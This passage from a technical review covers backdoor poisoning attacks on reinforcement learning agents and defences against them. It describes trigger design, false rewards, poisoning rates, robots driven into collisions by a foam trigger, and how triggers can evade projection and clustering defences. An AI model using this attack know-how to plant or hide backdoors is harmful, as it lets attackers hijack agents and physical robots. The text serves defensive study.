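Rathbun and colleagues also report that Daze preserves benign return much better than the earlier attacks, but the comparison with Q-Incept is doubtful. The returns they give for Q-Incept are identical to those *Adversarial Inception* reports at poisoning rates of 0.05% to 0.1%, not 0.3%. At 0.3%, agents poisoned by Q-Incept had average returns of 18,381 on Q\*bert and 583 on Pacman, close to Daze's 18,052 and 592. Against DQN, Daze succeeded 97% of the time on Q\*bert but only 74% on Breakout, where it needed a poisoning rate of 1% to reach 90%.

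Rathbun and colleagues then trained two agents in simulation and ran them on physical robots. One had to drive a small wheeled robot across an intersection without hitting another robot, and the other had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging in front of the depth camera. In simulation, Daze's success rates were 92% and 93%, and the agents kept 95% and 89% of their normal return. SleeperNets reached 99.8% at the intersection, but the average return fell by a third.

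Both agents did their jobs on the real robots when the foam was absent. When it was present, the first robot drove into the other one, and the second turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Rathbun and colleagues describe this as the first reinforcement learning backdoor to work on physical robots. Their evidence is videos and recorded speeds from a few runs, which show that the backdoor can still work after the move from simulation but not how often it does.

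### Do these attackers count as weak?

Neither Q-Incept nor Daze fits the weak attacker's permissions. Q-Incept changes the recorded action, although it would satisfy the looser rule that the environment must carry out whatever the agent chooses. Daze breaks even that rule. Its attacker also has more power than one who can only swap actions, because freezing the environment for a step may produce a result that no available action could. But the attacker can't change rewards, so Daze's success doesn't show what a weak attacker could do.

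Rathbun and colleagues implement Daze as a short piece of code wrapped around an ordinary simulator. An attacker who can already add a trigger in that code would need little more to make it ignore an action, and would then no longer be a weak attacker.

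## What the restriction leaves the defender

A client who trains an agent in-house and faces a weak attacker still controls the learning algorithm, the network's parameters and the record of the agent's actions. They also have all the data the agent learned from, although some of the observations and rewards in it are false. A client who buys a finished agent has only the agent. Most of the defences below suit a client who buys an agent, but one who trains it in-house can use them too.

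### Checking the rewards

The simplest defence is to compare each reward with the lowest and highest rewards the task can give. *Adversarial Inception* (Rathbun et al.) describes a detector that flags any reward outside this range. It raises no false alarms, because the real task never produces such a reward. Clipping instead replaces an impossible reward with the nearest possible one. This weakens the attack, but it leaves a false reward in the data and doesn't alert the developer.

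In the driving example, the real rewards are 1 and −1, so a range check catches SleeperNets' false rewards of 10 and −9. TrojDRL gives a false reward of −1 for going forward, which passes the check because the task also gives −1 when the car leaves the road. But that reward is too small to make the car turn right, so limiting rewards to this range protects the agent even though the check doesn't detect the attack.

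The protection from range checks depends on the task. When false rewards had to stay in range, SleeperNets still succeeded every time on Breakout, but at a poisoning rate of 0.3% it never succeeded on Frogger. Range checks also fail to detect Q-Incept, which keeps its rewards in range, and Daze, the simulator attack by Rathbun and colleagues, which changes no rewards.

A stricter check would test whether a reward is possible at that step. A reward of −1 is normal when the car leaves the road but impossible while the car is on it. This check requires a client who can calculate rewards independently.

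### Searching the training data

Kiourti and colleagues tested whether defences designed for image classifiers could find TrojDRL's backdoors. One of them, activation clustering, needs the training data, including the poisoned part. A client who leaves the training to a strong attacker doesn't have this data, but one who faces a weak attacker does.

Activation clustering runs the training inputs through the trained network and records how strongly its internal neurons respond. If the trigger produces a distinctive response, a clustering algorithm should group the poisoned inputs separately. It failed here, which Kiourti and colleagues attribute to only 0.025% of the states being poisoned.

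They used K-means, which places each point in the group with the nearest centre and tries to keep the groups compact. A very small group has little influence on the result. Suppose the algorithm forms two groups and the ordinary responses follow a bell curve. If one state in 4,000 is poisoned, splitting the ordinary states in half produces more compact groups than isolating the poisoned ones, unless the poisoned ones lie more than about 50 standard deviations away.

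For agents that learn from a stored dataset, *COPA* by Wu, Li and colleagues certifies how robust the agent is when an attacker has altered some of the episodes, rather than looking for the altered ones. A guarantee against arbitrary changes also covers a weak attacker. However, altering a small fraction of steps can affect many episodes. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, an attacker who alters every 4,000th step affects a quarter of them.

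### Searching the finished agent for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, another defence from image classification, needs the trained network but not the training data. For each action, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network choose that action, whatever else is on the screen. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor.

Kiourti and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on two poisoned Breakout agents. For the agent with a targeted backdoor, it found a patch close to the real grey square, which a developer could recognise by eye. For the agent with an untargeted backdoor, it found a different patch for each of the four actions, and none matched the real trigger. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger always leads to the same action, but an untargeted backdoor makes the agent act almost at random.

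The second result is less worrying for a client who faces a weak attacker, because TrojDRL's untargeted attack requires control of actions. But Neural Cleanse is not reliable against targeted backdoors either. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested how well several defences could tell triggered steps from clean ones in three Atari games with targeted TrojDRL backdoors. They used a score called AUROC, the probability that a defence rates a random triggered step as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and Neural Cleanse averaged 0.71. (Neither Kiourti and colleagues nor Guo and Huang say whether the attacker in these tests could force actions.)

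### Removing the trigger from observations

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, clean each observation before the agent sees it:

1. The client collects observations from an environment without triggers.
2. The defence finds the directions in which these observations vary most, which together form a "safe subspace".
3. When the agent is in use, the defence projects each new observation onto the safe subspace, which removes everything outside it.

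Suppose a robot has two sensors whose readings are always equal, such as (2, 2). The safe subspace is the line on which the two readings are equal. If the attacker's trigger adds 1 to the first reading and subtracts 1 from the second, the robot receives (3, 1). The projection moves this to the nearest point on the line, (2, 2), which removes the trigger completely. If the trigger adds 1 to both readings, the result, (3, 3), is already on the line, so the projection changes nothing. If it adds 1 to the first reading only, the projection turns (3, 2) into (2.5, 2.5), and part of the trigger remains.

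Bharti and colleagues prove that an agent with this defence comes within ε of the best possible return, even when the trigger is present. The number of clean interactions required is on the order of

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

where D is the number of values in an observation. For a game screen with 28,000 values, a γ of 0.99 and an ε of 1, this is 2.8 trillion, ignoring constants. Far fewer can be enough in practice. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, used 32,768 samples from Breakout, and the defence removed a small white square from the corner of the screen.

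The guarantee holds only if the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. Vyas and colleagues also tried a trigger that looks like part of the game, a tile missing from Breakout's wall in a way the game's rules don't allow. The defence left this trigger in place, and using more samples or more dimensions made little difference. The defence also took several days to run, longer than training the agent. They planted this backdoor with TrojDRL's strong attack, but a weak attacker could use the same trigger.

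In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the trigger's position matters. They say they adopt the weak attacker from TrojDRL, but one of their four attacks is a version of Q-Incept, which changes recorded actions.

Uddin and colleagues' agent helps run a mobile phone network. It sees eight measurements, such as download speed and signal strength, over 20 time steps, and chooses between an action that maintains the service and one that harms it. When they confined the trigger to directions outside the safe subspace, projection restored 100% of the lost return for all four attacks. This result was almost guaranteed, because projection removes exactly those directions.

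They then used a trigger that makes the network's ordinary measurements look worse, with lower speeds and more errors. The table shows how much of the lost return each defence restored.

| Attack | Share of the trigger outside the safe subspace | Restored by projection | Restored by an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
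| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% | 100% |

The autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce clean observations. Given an unusual observation, it tends to produce a more ordinary one. Unlike projection, it can learn curved relationships between measurements, which may be why it worked much better here.

Both defences need clean data, which is difficult to get if the attacker supplies the only environment. Projection worked with as few as eight clean samples when the trigger was outside the safe subspace. But when 10% of the samples contained the more realistic trigger, the return it restored after the BadRL attack fell from 99.9% to 0%, because the defence had learned to treat the trigger as normal.

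The limit on actions does little to help the defender here, because a weak attacker can choose the trigger as freely as a strong one. Rathbun and colleagues showed that attackers can design triggers to evade defences that rely on detecting or removing them.

### Watching the agent while it works

A trigger that looks normal on the screen may still produce unusual activity inside the network. Vyas and colleagues tested this on an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding lava. The trigger, a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares, made the agent walk into the lava. Without the trigger, the poisoned agent succeeded about 95% of the time, the same as an unpoisoned one.

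Their detector learns the normal range of each neuron's activity from 10,000 clean episodes, then flags a new episode if too many neurons fall outside their ranges. The best version, which treated the lowest and highest 2% of each neuron's normal activity as unusual, detected 92% of the episodes with triggers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Unlike activation clustering, the detector doesn't rely on poisoned examples forming a group, so their rarity in training doesn't matter.

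These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Vyas and colleagues tried nine pairs of limits and 80 thresholds and reported the best result, but a real defender would have no triggered episodes to test them on. The detector also judges whole episodes, so its warning could come after the agent has reached the lava.

PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang's own defence, checks each step as it happens and doesn't need access to the network. It learns how the agent normally behaves from 20,000 clean episodes. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, and treats high uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar behaviour. The model needs whole episodes, so PolicyGuard completes the current one with endings from recorded episodes and combines the results.

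PolicyGuard had an average AUROC of 0.86 against TrojDRL, compared with 0.90 for STRIP, an older defence. STRIP needs the probability the agent assigns to each action, which a client who trained the agent can easily get. PolicyGuard did far better than STRIP when the attacker had written the backdoor directly into the agent's code, but a weak attacker can't do that.

Guo and Huang also tested PolicyGuard against Q-Incept. PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps on Pong and 80% on Breakout, but wrongly flagged about 10% of clean steps in both games. If the trigger appears once in 1,000 steps, there would be about 100 false alarms for every triggered step, so a developer couldn't hand control to a person at every alarm.

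### Paying for true rewards

A defender who can't detect false rewards may still have a way to get some true ones, such as an audit or a secure connection. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* studies a bandit learner that can check the true reward in any round, though each check uses resources. False rewards harm a learner only if it uses them to estimate which arm is best. The learner can therefore check every reward until it has found the best arm with high confidence, then keep picking that arm and ignore later rewards.

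Over T rounds, this method needs on average about

Σ (log T)/Δᵢ²

checks, where Δᵢ is again the gap between the best arm's mean reward and arm i's. For two arms with means of 0.8 and 0.5, a million rounds require about 150 checks, ignoring constants. The learner's regret then grows only like log T, even if the attacker falsifies every unchecked reward. The paper also proves that any learner needs on the order of log T checks to achieve this against every attack.

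The learner must be able to keep checking until it is confident. If it has a fixed budget of B checks for K arms, it can check each arm about B/K times, which leaves an error of about √(K/B) in each estimate. It can't reliably tell apart arms that differ by less than this, so in the worst case its regret is on the order of T√(K/B) over T rounds. With ten arms, 1,000 checks and a million rounds, this regret is about 100,000.

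A fixed number of checks is more useful if the attacker has a limited budget C and must act before the learner picks an arm. With B checks over T rounds, regret from the attack is then at most about the smaller of C and T/√B, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms. Over a million rounds, 10,000 checks would limit this regret to about 10,000, even if C were 100,000. A similar result holds against an attacker who acts after the learner picks an arm, but only if the learner knows C.

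The paper leaves the extension to reinforcement learning for future work, which is much harder because the state changes. A bandit learner only has to estimate one average reward per arm, while a reinforcement learning agent has to learn about every action in every state, including where it leads. An Atari game has far too many states to check one by one.

True rewards also don't correct false observations. In the earlier two-state task, suppose the agent moves to state 2 but the attacker shows it state 1. If the agent stays, it earns a true reward of 0.6, but it will credit this to staying in state 1, which earns 0.25. The agent would need verified states as well as verified rewards.

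Detecting an attack takes much less checking than learning safely despite it. TrojDRL falsifies about one reward in 4,000. If a client who can calculate the true rewards checks 12,000 random steps, or 0.015% of an 80-million-step training run, there is a 95% chance that they include at least one poisoned step. If the attacker falsifies one reward in 100,000, the client has to check about 300,000 steps for the same chance. Detection also requires that the false reward differ from the true one and that the client calculate the true reward from the real state. If the client used the observations instead, an attacker with enough control over them could show a crash that never happened and report the correct penalty for it.
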